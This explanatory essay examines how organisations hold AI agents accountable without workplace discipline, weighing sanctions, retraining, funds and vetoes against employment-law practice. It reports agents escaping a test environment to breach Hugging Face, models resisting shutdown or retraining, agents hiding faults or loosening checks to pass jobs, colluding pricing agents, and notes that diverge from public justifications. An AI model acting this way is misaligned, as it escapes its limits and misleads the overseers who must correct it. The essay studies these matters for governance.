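# How organisations hold AI agents accountable without workplace discipline

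## AI agents, workplace discipline and what sanctions are for

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited step-by-step human direction. Companies give agents work that employees also do, such as answering customers or paying bills, and some firms list them on their organisation charts. Employees who break the rules can be warned, demoted or, in the end, dismissed under a disciplinary policy. An AI agent has no employment contract, pay or career. The organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do, called the deployer, therefore has to ask what discipline achieves with people and how much of that it can achieve by other means.

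In an invented case, a company's accounts department has a written rule to check the ledger before resending any payment the bank has not confirmed. On Tuesday a clerk pays a supplier's invoice for £4,800. Her screen freezes before the confirmation appears, she presses the button again, and the supplier receives £9,600. On Thursday an AI agent that handles other invoices for the department pays one for the same amount, gets a time-out message from the bank's system instead of a confirmation, and pays it again.

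In both cases the company can ask the supplier to return the money. The clerk's manager can also talk to her, warn her, take away her authority to make payments or, if it keeps happening, dismiss her. With the agent, the manager can rewrite its instructions, cut its access to the bank, replace its underlying model or shut it down. Some of these measures resemble discipline, and cutting off a login is much the same act whether a person or an agent was using it. Whether they achieve what discipline does depends on what an agent is and what the company wanted from discipline.

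### What an AI agent consists of

Definitions of AI agents vary, but Inria (2026), the French research institute for computer science, finds that all those it compares include some autonomy in reaching a goal and a connection with the environment, with several agents working together. In an accounts department, the connection matters most. A language model on its own only produces text, which a person has to act on, but an agent can act by itself, even on wrong information. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) adds that an agent can inherit very wide permissions, the technically enforced rules about which data, tools and actions it can use.

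The agent works in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing the goal ("pay the approved invoices due this week"), the department's rules and a list of available tools. The model outputs text that includes a request to use a tool, such as one that fetches the list of invoices. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The next output is a request to pay £4,800 into an account. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the program reaches a limit on steps. On Thursday, the payment request returned the time-out message. The text now contained both the rule about the ledger and an error that looked like a failed payment, and the model's next output was a second payment request. The program ran that too, because its design didn't require a person's approval.

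"The agent" in this story covers several things that a manager needs to keep apart. The model is the trained network. It usually sits on the servers of a provider (the company that supplies the model or the agent) and serves many customers at once. The running instance is one pass through the loop, with its own text, and it ends when the task ends. Ten instances may be running at once. Memory is whatever the surrounding software saves from one run and loads into a later one, and the deployer can edit, copy or delete it. Credentials are the passwords and keys that identify the agent to the bank and the ledger.

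A clerk who makes a payment twice remembers making it, holds the login and will be back on Monday. An AI instance that does the same may have ended before anyone opens the bank statement, and its memory may hold no trace of the mistake, yet its credentials are still valid for the next instance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes a "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's action to the human behind it, from a "thick" identity, which picks out a discrete agent with stable goals and attributes the action to that agent. The accounts department can establish a thin identity from its own records of who set the agent up and which credentials it used. A thick identity is much harder to establish, and a warning seems to need one, because a warning makes sense only if its recipient will still be the same agent next month.

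### An ordinary disciplinary case

In Great Britain, an employer who disciplined the clerk would usually be judged against Acas' *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015). Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, is a public body that advises employers and workers. Departing from the Code does not in itself make an employer liable, but employment tribunals take the Code into account. In relevant cases, they can raise or reduce an award by up to 25 per cent if one side unreasonably ignored it.

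Under the Code, a rule should be in writing, specific and clear, as the ledger rule is. The employer should then establish the facts, and in misconduct cases different people should carry out the investigation and the hearing where practicable. If the employer needs to suspend the clerk in the meantime, the suspension should be brief and on full pay, and the employer should make clear that it is not a disciplinary action. Suspension is the step that most resembles switching an agent off, and the Code does not treat it as a sanction.

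If there is a case to answer, the employer gives the clerk written notice of the allegation, the possible consequences and normally the evidence. She can bring a colleague or a trade union representative to the meeting, where she can set out her side, ask questions and call witnesses. She might explain, for example, that the screen had been freezing all month and that she had reported it twice. The employer decides only after the meeting. The usual sequence is a written warning, then a final written warning if the problem recurs within a set period, then dismissal or another penalty such as demotion. An employer can go straight to a final warning where the harm is serious, and gross misconduct such as theft can justify dismissal without notice, but only after a fair process. The clerk can appeal, if possible to a manager not involved in the case.

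A first duplicate payment of £4,800 would probably not get that far. According to the Code's foreword, which is not part of the statutory text, "a quiet word is often all that is required". Acas's draft revision of the Code keeps the basic formal steps but puts informal resolution first and narrows the circumstances for suspension. Acas (2026) estimates that formal disciplinary and grievance procedures cost UK employers £2.36 billion a year, and that informal resolution costs a tenth as much. The consultation closed on 23 September 2026, and David Taylor, in *Consulting on updates to the Acas disciplinary and grievance Code*, expects the new version to take effect in 2027. So even with people, the day-to-day work of a disciplinary system is mostly finding out what happened and getting someone to do the job differently, and punishment is a small part of it.

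American employers can skip nearly all of this. The US government's *Termination guidance for employers* explains that every state except Montana allows "at-will" employment, which either side can end at any time and for any reason that is not illegal. Discrimination and retaliation for reporting unsafe practices are illegal reasons, and employees with a signed contract, a union agreement or a public-sector job may have more protection. Otherwise the employer could dismiss the clerk by Tuesday evening without a hearing. In England, Scotland and Wales, by contrast, employees will gain protection against ordinary unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years from 1 January 2027, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights*.

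Hearings and appeals protect employees, but a sanction can work without them. American employers can often dismiss people without either, and dismissal is still an effective sanction because losing a job hurts American workers as it does British ones. The main difficulty with AI agents is therefore that they have nothing for a sanction to take away, and their lack of a hearing matters less.

### Why the policy binds the clerk and not the software

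The clerk's contract commits her to work under her employer's rules in return for pay, which is why the policy binds her. She also had notice of the rule. Under the Code, employers should help staff understand the rules and know where to find them. Finally, she was able to comply, because the ledger was one click away. If it had been offline all afternoon, or if nobody had ever shown her how to open it, a warning would be hard to defend.

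None of these conditions holds for the agent, although two of them appear to. The clearest failure is the contract, because the company's contract is with the provider and the agent has none. Acas (2015) notes that its Code applies mainly to people legally classed as employees.

Notice is trickier, because the agent's instructions contained the ledger rule word for word, and a manager might fairly say that the agent "knew" it as well as the clerk did. But a rule in the instructions is an input that makes some outputs more likely. The agent may check the ledger every time in most runs, but that reliability does not show whether anyone has accepted an obligation. A clerk who ignores the rule has broken an undertaking, whereas an agent's departure from it shows the company that the instruction was not enough to secure the behaviour.

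The ability to comply is similar. An agent without access to the ledger cannot check it, but this does not excuse the agent as it would excuse the clerk. The missing access is a design fault that someone at the deployer or the provider has to fix.

### Five things discipline does

Scholars classify the purposes of accountability in different ways. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey literature from several disciplines and identify control, learning and trust. They also report remedies for failures in public services: correcting the error, sanctioning those responsible, compensating for harm and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. In a workplace, these purposes and remedies reduce to five functions.

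Discipline deters when the expectation of a sanction (a penalty imposed on an actor because of what it did) influences a choice the actor has yet to make. On a busy Friday, the clerk checks the ledger partly because she would rather not explain a second duplicate payment. Deterrence works only if she can foresee the sanction and would mind receiving it.

Discipline can also remove a person's ability to do harm. A clerk who loses her authority to make payments cannot pay anything twice. This works whatever she thinks of the decision, whereas deterrence depends heavily on her attitude.

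A warning is mainly meant to correct behaviour. Under the Code, a written warning must state what change in behaviour the employer requires and by when, and in practice it often comes with training or a better checklist. Having several grades of sanction helps. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) counts reform as perhaps the most important thing sanctions make possible, and cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that institutions with sanctions of differing severity were more likely to succeed in managing shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems.

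Discipline is least useful for repairing the loss, since a warning doesn't recover the £4,800. The investigation establishes how much money went where, and the company can then recover it from the supplier, but it would have had to do that even if it had disciplined no one.

Finally, disciplining someone shows the person's colleagues that the rules apply, and that they apply fairly. Under the Code, employers should act consistently. If the clerk gets a warning and the manager's favourite goes unpunished for the same mistake, the rest of the department will conclude that the ledger rule doesn't bind everyone.

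With an employee, one measure can serve several of these ends at once. Dismissing the clerk removes her, deters others and makes the rule visible, and nobody needs to work out which effect did the most good. With an AI agent, the organisation has to consider each end separately, because a measure that achieves one may do nothing for the others.

### Accountability as a relation

Workplace discipline is one form of accountability. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the actor can be a single official and the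 forum can be a superior, so this definition also fits the clerk and her manager. She explains her conduct, he questions and judges it, and she may receive a warning.

Bovens defends the last element against scholars who think reporting and debate are enough. He argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from supplying information. He prefers the word "consequences" because it also covers rewards and informal penalties such as bad publicity. By his definition, a company that only publishes every action its agent takes is transparent but not yet accountable. He also distinguishes accountability from control, which covers every means of directing conduct, including orders and incentives. Cutting the agent's access to the bank is a form of control, and it becomes part of an accountability relation only when someone has to explain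 the double payment to someone else who can judge the explanation and act on it.

Writers differ on who the actor is when an AI agent pays twice. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adopts Bovens's scheme and treats its last step as essential: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." His forum, however, questions a responsible party, such as the developers, and he adds a separate step in which the judgement leads to changes in the AI system, so people can be sanctioned while the software is corrected. Cranefield and Oren want software agents themselves to give and demand accounts, and they expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable in order to avoid a sanction. *How to Count AIs* goes further and argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents themselves accountable, since they may pursue goals that their human principals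 did not foresee.

The disagreement is largely about deterrence. If an agent counts an expected penalty against an action when deciding what to do, there is some point in making it the actor. Cranefield and Oren assume that a rational agent does this, but the agent in the accounts department is a language model in a loop, and how such a system responds to a threatened penalty has to be tested. Kun's arrangement does not depend on the result, because the people in it have jobs and reputations to lose. But it does have what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One employee wrote the agent's instructions, another connected it to the bank, and the provider trained the model, so each can blame the others.

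| Function of discipline | Question for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Deterring | Does the prospect of a penalty change what an agent does when it has no pay, job or career to lose? |
| Removing from a position to do harm | What must the company shut off (instance, model or credentials), and could another instance carry on with the same access? |
| Correcting conduct | Which changes last beyond the present run, and how can the company tell that they worked? |
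| Repairing loss | Which actions can the company reverse, and who pays for the rest? |
| Showing colleagues that rules apply fairly | What do employees need to see when an agent makes a mistake that would earn one of them a warning? |

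## Why a sanction does not reach an AI agent as it reaches an employee

A sanction deters an actor only if the actor foresees it, minds it, will still be around when it is imposed, and cannot escape it by taking on a new identity. An accounts clerk who has paid an invoice twice meets all four conditions without anyone having to arrange it. She knows that another duplicate payment could bring a written warning, and she wants to keep her job. She will still work there next month, and if the company dismisses her, she can't return under another name. An AI agent that makes the same mistake meets these conditions much less well.

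### Foresight, minding and persistence

Foresight is the easiest requirement for an AI agent to meet. A language model asked what follows from paying a supplier twice will usually give a sensible account of the awkward phone call, the investigation and the loss of payment access. If the company writes a penalty into the agent's instructions, those words also influence its next output.

It is much harder to show that an agent minds a sanction. Rewards and penalties steer people by appealing to their self-interest, and in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. The invoice agent has a goal of a sort, since its outputs tend towards getting this week's invoices paid, but losing its bank access next month would not hinder that goal. A penalty could matter to the agent only if it interfered with the present task,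 or if training had left the model with a lasting preference for staying in operation.

AI agents also mostly lack persistence. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that a call to a language model is often stateless, meaning that nothing carries over to the next call unless developers build a way to carry it over. The company could save a reprimand to the agent's memory, and next week's instance would load it. But that instance would lose nothing, either when the reprimand was issued or when it was loaded. The reprimand would just be information to it, like a note in the handbook for a new employee.

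*Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes rules for knowledge bases that many agents edit, accepts that sanctions do not affect stateless agents as they affect employees, and uses them for other purposes. Slowing an agent down limits the harm it can do, whether or not it responds to the threat, and alerts its operator that something needs fixing.

### Predicting a consequence and bearing it

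People who foresee a punishment nearly always mind it, so foreseeing and minding are easy to confuse. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, separates them by imagining an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the convergence tolerance, the setting that determines how settled an answer must be before the program accepts it. The job would then finish, but the fault in the physics would be hidden. The agent may predict this and still make the change if its deployment rewards finished jobs strongly enough. Better prediction could even help it find neater shortcuts. A scientist tempted to do the same knows that she may personally suffer consequences.

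DeBardeleben calls this mismatch the accountability asymmetry. The consequences of misusing authority can fall on the person who made the choice, but when an AI system misuses it, they fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system. Engineers may update the model, restrict its tools or shut it down. These measures can be useful, but he classes them as engineering feedback. They change an artefact or the arrangements around it, and the system had no job or professional standing at risk when it selected the action.

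DeBardeleben's main example is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploits, had reduced its refusals of hacking requests and had relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" because, on the evidence he had, it was still pursuing its assigned objective. It was people who then had to explain what had happened and change the arrangements.

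A company that overlooks the asymmetry can easily offer one safeguard as a substitute for another, so DeBardeleben separates four:

Alignment steers the model's behaviour towards what people intend. A well-aligned invoice agent would check the ledger nearly every time, but it would still have no stake in the result. Accountability, in a narrower sense than Bovens's, makes an actor's future depend on its present decisions, and it applies to the clerk and her manager. Liability gives the deployer or the provider a reason to prevent harm, because they may have to pay for it, but it affects the model only through their choices about deployment. Structural trust is confidence in the operating setup, in which the agent has limited authority and people can review and reverse what it does. It does not make the model a responsible actor either.

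DeBardeleben partly agrees that liability is enough, and his argument depends on it. Nobody tries to hold an autopilot accountable, and the law deals with the people who design and use it. But a company's liability for a duplicate payment won't stop the payment when the bank's system times out, unless someone has turned that liability into a control beforehand.

### Copies, new versions and new credentials

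Suppose ten instances of the invoice agent are running on the same model and instructions, and all tend to treat a time-out as a failed payment. Shutting down the one that paid an invoice twice leaves nine with the same flaw. When a careless clerk leaves, her carelessness goes with her, but the agent's flaw lies in the model and instructions that all ten instances share. Sharing instructions also makes the flaw easier to correct, because one change reaches all ten instances at once, while a warning to one clerk does not correct her colleagues.

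Copying also makes it unclear whom to sanction. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content so long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only punishing both would work. Instances of a model could resemble either pair. If they all share one goal, ending a single conversation barely sets that goal back. If each pursues only the request in front of it, punishing one will not deter the rest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), partly because of the risk that models will act to avoid shutdown. According to the article, keeping the weights will not have the intended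 effect if the goals belong to instances or to groups of them.

New versions raise a similar difficulty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a developer who, after a sanction on "Model A", might release "Model A.1" with one per cent of its parameters shifted to reset its reputation. The paper finds no accepted threshold at which a sanctioned agent becomes a new one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes AI agents as lacking "identity friction". People find it hard to change their bodies and social ties, while a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts.

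Within a single company this matters less, since the company issues the credentials and can refuse new ones. It matters more on an open market, where a customer may know nothing about an agent except its ratings. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model such a market. A good and well-established reputation brings an agent more business. At any point it can keep working honestly, or it can take what customers have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start again from a worse position. Reputation keeps it honest only if

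future income lost + cost of starting again + any forfeited deposit > immediate gain from cheating.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a new identity would cost an agent £50 to set up and reduce its earnings by £200 a month for six months. Cheating and then switching identity would cost it £1,250. If a customer has entrusted it with £5,000, the risk to its reputation is not enough to deter it, and it would also have to forfeit a deposit of more than £3,750 for cheating to leave it worse off. A better reputation makes the problem harder in one respect, because it attracts more business and so puts more money within the agent's reach. Gatta and colleagues find that deposits can also raise the cost of honest operation and affect how much effort an honest agent puts into quality.

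The model assumes that the agent maximises its income over time. This assumption fits the person or firm collecting the money better than it fits a language model, so the result mainly shows how to discipline whoever is behind an agent when that person or firm is hard to find.

### Retraining and punishment

Part of how developers train AI models looks very much like punishment. A program scores the model's outputs, and a poor score leads to small changes in the parameters that make similar outputs less likely. *How to Count AIs* compares this to reprimanding a puppy that urinates indoors. The puppy may learn the intended rule, or only that the living room is off limits.

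A training penalty works by changing the model, whether or not the model foresaw it. Deterrence leaves the actor unchanged and influences its choices through the prospect of a penalty. An accounts clerk may check the ledger for years to avoid a warning, even if she never receives one, but a training penalty has no effect unless someone applies it. Retraining can therefore correct a model's behaviour, as discipline corrects an employee's, without deterring the choice that led to it.

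Training and sanctions are not completely separate, however. Training might produce a model that takes account of penalties described to it later, and *How to Count AIs* predicts that capable agents will do this even with penalties they never met in training. A model might also produce different outputs because it anticipates retraining. The article describes goal preservation, in which an AI system resists changes to its goals because those changes would stop it from achieving its present ones. Such an agent would act to avoid retraining, perhaps by behaving well or by hiding the behaviour that would prompt it.

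The accounts department can rarely retrain the model behind its agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, traces much of the ability of today's agents to training inside the organisations that develop the models. A typical deployer can change the instructions and the surrounding software, but it only rents the model. Some providers let customers adjust a copy, and a company with the right staff can retrain a model that its developer has published openly. Most deployers, however, can only report the fault and wait for a new version, which goes to every customer, including those whose agents never made a duplicate payment.

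Reid and colleagues note that training works best where a program can check the output and mistakes surface quickly. It should therefore correct duplicate payments more reliably than tactless replies to angry suppliers.

### Giving an agent something to lose

*How to Count AIs* disputes the assumption, made so far in this section, that a sanction needs someone to mind it. The paper treats an agent as a system that tends to bring about some outcome and adjusts its behaviour when doing so becomes harder or easier. Even *E. coli* bacteria meet this definition, since they move towards nutrients and away from toxins. A penalty can therefore work if it impedes the agent's goal and the agent learns of it while running, even if the agent feels no fear or pain and is not conscious. The paper offers an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal incentives,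 though this is a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment.

Some argue that sanctioning only the people responsible for an agent leaves a gap. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, the punishment would miss the person best placed to prevent the attack, who knows his plans and can choose not to carry them out. Walmart can't watch every employee all the time. Deployers face the same difficulty with agents that make many decisions no person reviews, and checking every decision would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

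*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests what an agent might have to lose. In Roman law, a slave owner could grant a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business on the owner's behalf, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance to cover damage an AI agent causes. Other material sanctions include restricting the agent's access to communication networks, making it pay for its computing power, and giving it a bank account that deactivates when the money runs out. The paper's precedent for sanctioning a thing directly is the ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a judgment when its owners are out of reach, without anyone having to believe it is conscious.

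The accounts department could try a small version by putting £10,000 in a fund for the invoice agent, deducting every duplicate payment and having the program end the run when the fund is empty. Two duplicates of £4,800 would leave £400, and a third would stop the agent with invoices still unpaid. If the agent's outputs tend towards paying invoices, checking the ledger is now a better way to get them paid. This is the strongest form of the opposing case, because the penalty falls within the task and hinders the goal the agent already has.

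Without an experiment, it would still be hard to tell whether the fund itself had made the difference or the extra text had only drawn attention to duplicates. The company also owns the money, so a deduction costs it nothing unless the money goes to someone else.

A fund is more clearly useful to outsiders, because it can compensate a supplier or customer even if it never influences the agent's output. But if the owner's liability is capped, the victim bears any loss above the cap. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises a related objection to legal personhood for AI, which could shield companies and leave injured people suing AI defendants with no assets. Compulsory insurance is one possible safeguard. Someone also has to build in the sanction, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that developers and users are unlikely to be keen on penalties that lose them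 business.

### Reasons to hide a fault

DeBardeleben accepts that future AI systems could develop a lasting interest in their own operation or reputation, and that penalties might then influence them. He doubts that anyone should deliberately create such an interest, because a system with strong incentives to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide defects to keep its authority.

The invoice agent's fund shows how that could happen. Suppose the agent loses £1,000 for each duplicate payment it reports, and the company discovers one in five of those it conceals. Reporting then costs the agent less on average only if the penalty for concealment is more than £5,000. A lower penalty gives the agent a reason to conceal the payment. An agent with nothing at stake has no such reason, although it might still hide a fault because its task rewards appearing successful. Clerks hide mistakes too,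 but they already need their jobs, whereas the designers of the fund would be giving the agent a motive themselves.

Designers might not have to give an AI agent a reason to avoid shutdown. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the technical literature predicts that any sufficiently goal-directed system will resist shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any objective. The article cites three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, according to which agents that meet seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or in some cases to cause it to be pressed, even when this leaves them worse off. Patience makes an agent more useful but can also strengthen this incentive. *How to Count AIs* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same prediction, that if agents need money and computing power for whatever they pursue, the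 law can influence them by threatening to take these away. Legal ownership would keep their resources where authorities could see and confiscate them, and the more an agent could achieve lawfully, the less it would gain by breaking away.

Whether a sanction can deter an AI agent depends on how much power the agent has. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) imagines a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, that needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If the threat of punishment is credible, the system buys the zinc because that is cheaper. It steals only when punishing it would cost people more than the theft did. This argument applies to a system too weak to evade punishment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a system that can replicate and secure its own computing power and energy, and concludes that legal liability,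 economic sanctions and even force might not work against it.

*Superintelligence and Law* looks for an alternative to sanctions. It borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that people can adopt rules as standards for their own conduct, whatever the prospect of punishment. An agent designed on that model would check the ledger because the rule requires it. It is unclear whether anyone can build such an agent, and it would be hard to tell it from one that merely behaves as if it accepted the rule. In DeBardeleben's terms, the agent would be aligned but would still have nothing at stake.

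For material sanctions to deter as their supporters hope, the penalty would have to change the agent's outputs at the moment of choice and fall on whatever carries the goal, whether that is an instance, a model or a group of them. The company would have to catch enough concealed faults to keep honesty better for the agent than concealment, and the agent could have no other source of money, computing power or credentials. DeBardeleben's case for relying on the surrounding controls requires much less. It holds for any agent that has no lasting stake in its own future, and for any agent that has such a stake but finds evasion easier than compliance. An agent that had such a stake, could not evade the penalty and behaved better because of it would prove him wrong, and he allows that such an agent is possible in principle.

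## What experiments show about penalties, warnings and vetoes

Most experiments that penalise AI agents take place in games, because games give each agent a score that researchers can take points off. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes one game that comes fairly close to a disciplinary policy. It is a simulated market with written rules, warnings, rising fines, suspension and a way back to good standing.

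### A market with warnings and fines

Two firms, each run by a language model, sell the same two products. In every round each firm decides how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total, and the price of a product falls as the firms make more of it. Economists call this Cournot competition. Each model's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, up to 30 rounds of market history, and the notes the model wrote for itself in earlier rounds. The two models cannot send each other messages.

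The game copies one from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which one firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other firm has the same costs the other way round. Each product's price in dollars is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. If each firm does the best it can given what the other is making, it makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product and produces 60 units, customers get fewer units, prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. In the 2024 study, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market this way without any instruction to collude. In all ten runs with these costs, the lower-cost producer of each product ended up with nearly the whole market for it.

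Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the game under three regimes. The first had no rules. In the second, a fixed notice in the prompt prohibited firms from coordinating output with competitors, specialising in some products while leaving others to a competitor, or holding back output to raise prices. The notice mentioned possible monitoring but set no penalty. In the third, a program checked the market every round and imposed sanctions.

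The program looked for four patterns: firms changing their output together, firms' quantities staying unusually close, one firm dominating a product, and one firm concentrating on a single product. It used fixed thresholds, not a language model's judgement. A firm that crossed a threshold first got a warning with no fine. If the pattern continued, the program fined the firm 35 per cent of its profit for the round, then 75 per cent, then all of it, with a minimum of $200. The last step was suspension, which stopped the firm from producing anything for a set period, such as five rounds. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level, and a firm that kept improving returned to good standing.

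The agents learned about this from a block of text in each round's prompt. It listed the kinds of conduct the program monitored, the firm's own status, any penalties so far, the other firm's status and advice on recovery. In round 25 of one run, for example, a firm operated by GPT-5 Mini got a notice with a penalty rate of 100 per cent of profits, a total of $3,028.20 already paid and advice to "diversify across commodities".

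The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from dividing the market.

With the costs above, dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round. A first-level fine takes 35 per cent of $1,800, or $630, so if fines were the only sanction, the program would have to catch the firm at least 57 per cent of the time to cancel that gain. The highest fine takes the whole $1,800, so catching the firm 20 per cent of the time would be enough. The agent only has to choose quantities that bring in more profit after fines.

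### The results

The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model running both firms and three with different models. Each regime had 90 runs. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what independent firms would do. With the costs above, a complete division of the market scores 4.

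| Result over 90 runs | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. A statistical test that counts each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.03, the lowest value possible with six observations. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With Grok-4 Fast running both firms, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the prohibition, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

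Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from this result that prohibitions do not reliably bind AI agents under pressure to optimise, and that consequences can change behaviour even if the agents do not accept the rule. The result is large and consistent enough to take seriously, but it is harder to say which part of the third regime produced it.

### Penalty, information or monitoring

The third regime added real deductions from agents' profits, but agents also got a new notice every round, learned whether their own conduct had triggered the monitoring program, saw the other firm's status and read advice on what to do differently. Any of these could have changed what they produced, and the study has no regime with the notices but not the fines, or the fines but not the advice. The researchers varied the prominence of the fines and the timing and number of credits in trials while choosing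 their settings, but they don't report the results.

The advice matters especially because the notice told firms to spread their output across both products, which was also how they got a low tier. An agent could therefore have scored well by following the advice and ignoring the fines. The written prohibition also named specialisation but had little effect, so telling the agents what not to do was not enough by itself. However, the prohibition used the same text in every round and also told each firm to maximise its own profit, whereas the enforced rules came with feedback on what the firm had just done.

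Monitoring alone probably explains little, because the prohibition already mentioned it and the agents could observe the monitoring program only through the notices and fines.

The threat of sanctions was not enough to deter the agents in most runs. Every notice, from the first round on, warned that violations could lead to penalties or suspension, yet the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the runs with sanctions, the first one took effect around the fifth round on average. So the agents mostly changed course after the program had acted against them, which is closer to correcting conduct than to preventing it. Some deterrence may still have followed, since an agent that has been fined once can better predict the next fine.

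The threshold for recovery may help explain why the mean tier fell no further than 1.8. The program measured dominance by summing the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 1 if one firm has the whole market and 0.5 if two firms split it equally. Independent firms with the costs above would reach about 0.54. The scoring scale counts anything over about 0.62 as moderate collusion, but a firm could earn relief from its fines at 0.65, so an agent could meet the program's requirements and still divide the market to a moderate degree.

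It is also unclear whether the score measures collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to each other, which outcomes cannot establish. In a cartel, a firm that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. Two firms may arrive at the same prices without that threat because of how each makes its decisions. A firm in the Cournot game might stop making its $50 product just because the $40 one earns more. The enforced rules clearly reduced specialisation, but they may not have broken up an arrangement between the agents.

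Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues were testing their own framework. They screened several versions of the enforced rules, kept one that reduced severe collusion, fixed its settings and then collected new runs for the comparison, which guards against picking a version that had done well by chance. They describe no similar search for a better written prohibition, so the comparison is between tuned enforcement and a single untuned prohibition. They also acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, new entrants and much else, and that agents might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), companies began using language models to set prices too recently to have produced much public data, so nobody can yet check such findings against real markets at scale.

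### Logging, revision and veto

A fine leaves an agent free to do the prohibited thing and pay for it. An organisation can also intervene before the action takes effect. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared three kinds of oversight in a repeated game in which two firms set prices. Under passive logging, the regulator only recorded what the agents did. Under one-shot revision, it could ask an agent once to reconsider its price. Under a hard veto, it could block the price. Anto and Vazquez measured whether prices stayed above the competitive level, roughly the price independent firms would set.

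The best intervention depended on the model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level. DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded more to a request for revision, which pushed its prices past the competitive level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three interventions. A company that tested its controls on one of these models and then switched to another could easily end up with the wrong control.

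Anto and Vazquez attribute the differences to what they call the agent's theory of the rule, which they infer from each agent's notes. DeepSeek's notes described the regulator's price cap as a target to overshoot. Claude's notes presented the lower price as its own discovery about the market. GPT-5.4 mini's notes described the cap as a firm limit, and its prices stayed just under it. Those prices complied with the rule as the regulator enforced it, so they were not defiance, even though the rule allowed more than its makers wanted.

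A veto works whether or not the agent minds it, but it stops only the actions its rule covers. Suppose the accounts department from the earlier example had its bank block any payment over £5,000 by the invoice agent. The agent could still pay the same £4,800 invoice twice, because each payment is under the limit. To stop the duplicate, the bank would have to check each payment against earlier ones.

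The study also found that agents' own accounts did not reliably reveal how they were treating the rule. Anto and Vazquez collected each agent's private notes, its public justification and a structured flag on which it disclosed what it was doing. The public justification sometimes left out a strategy that appeared in the notes, and sometimes the notes did not reveal the strategy clearly either. The flag was the clearest of the three, but it was also unreliable. A manager who wants to know whether a warning has worked would do better to check later payments than to ask the agent.

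### Agents that punish each other

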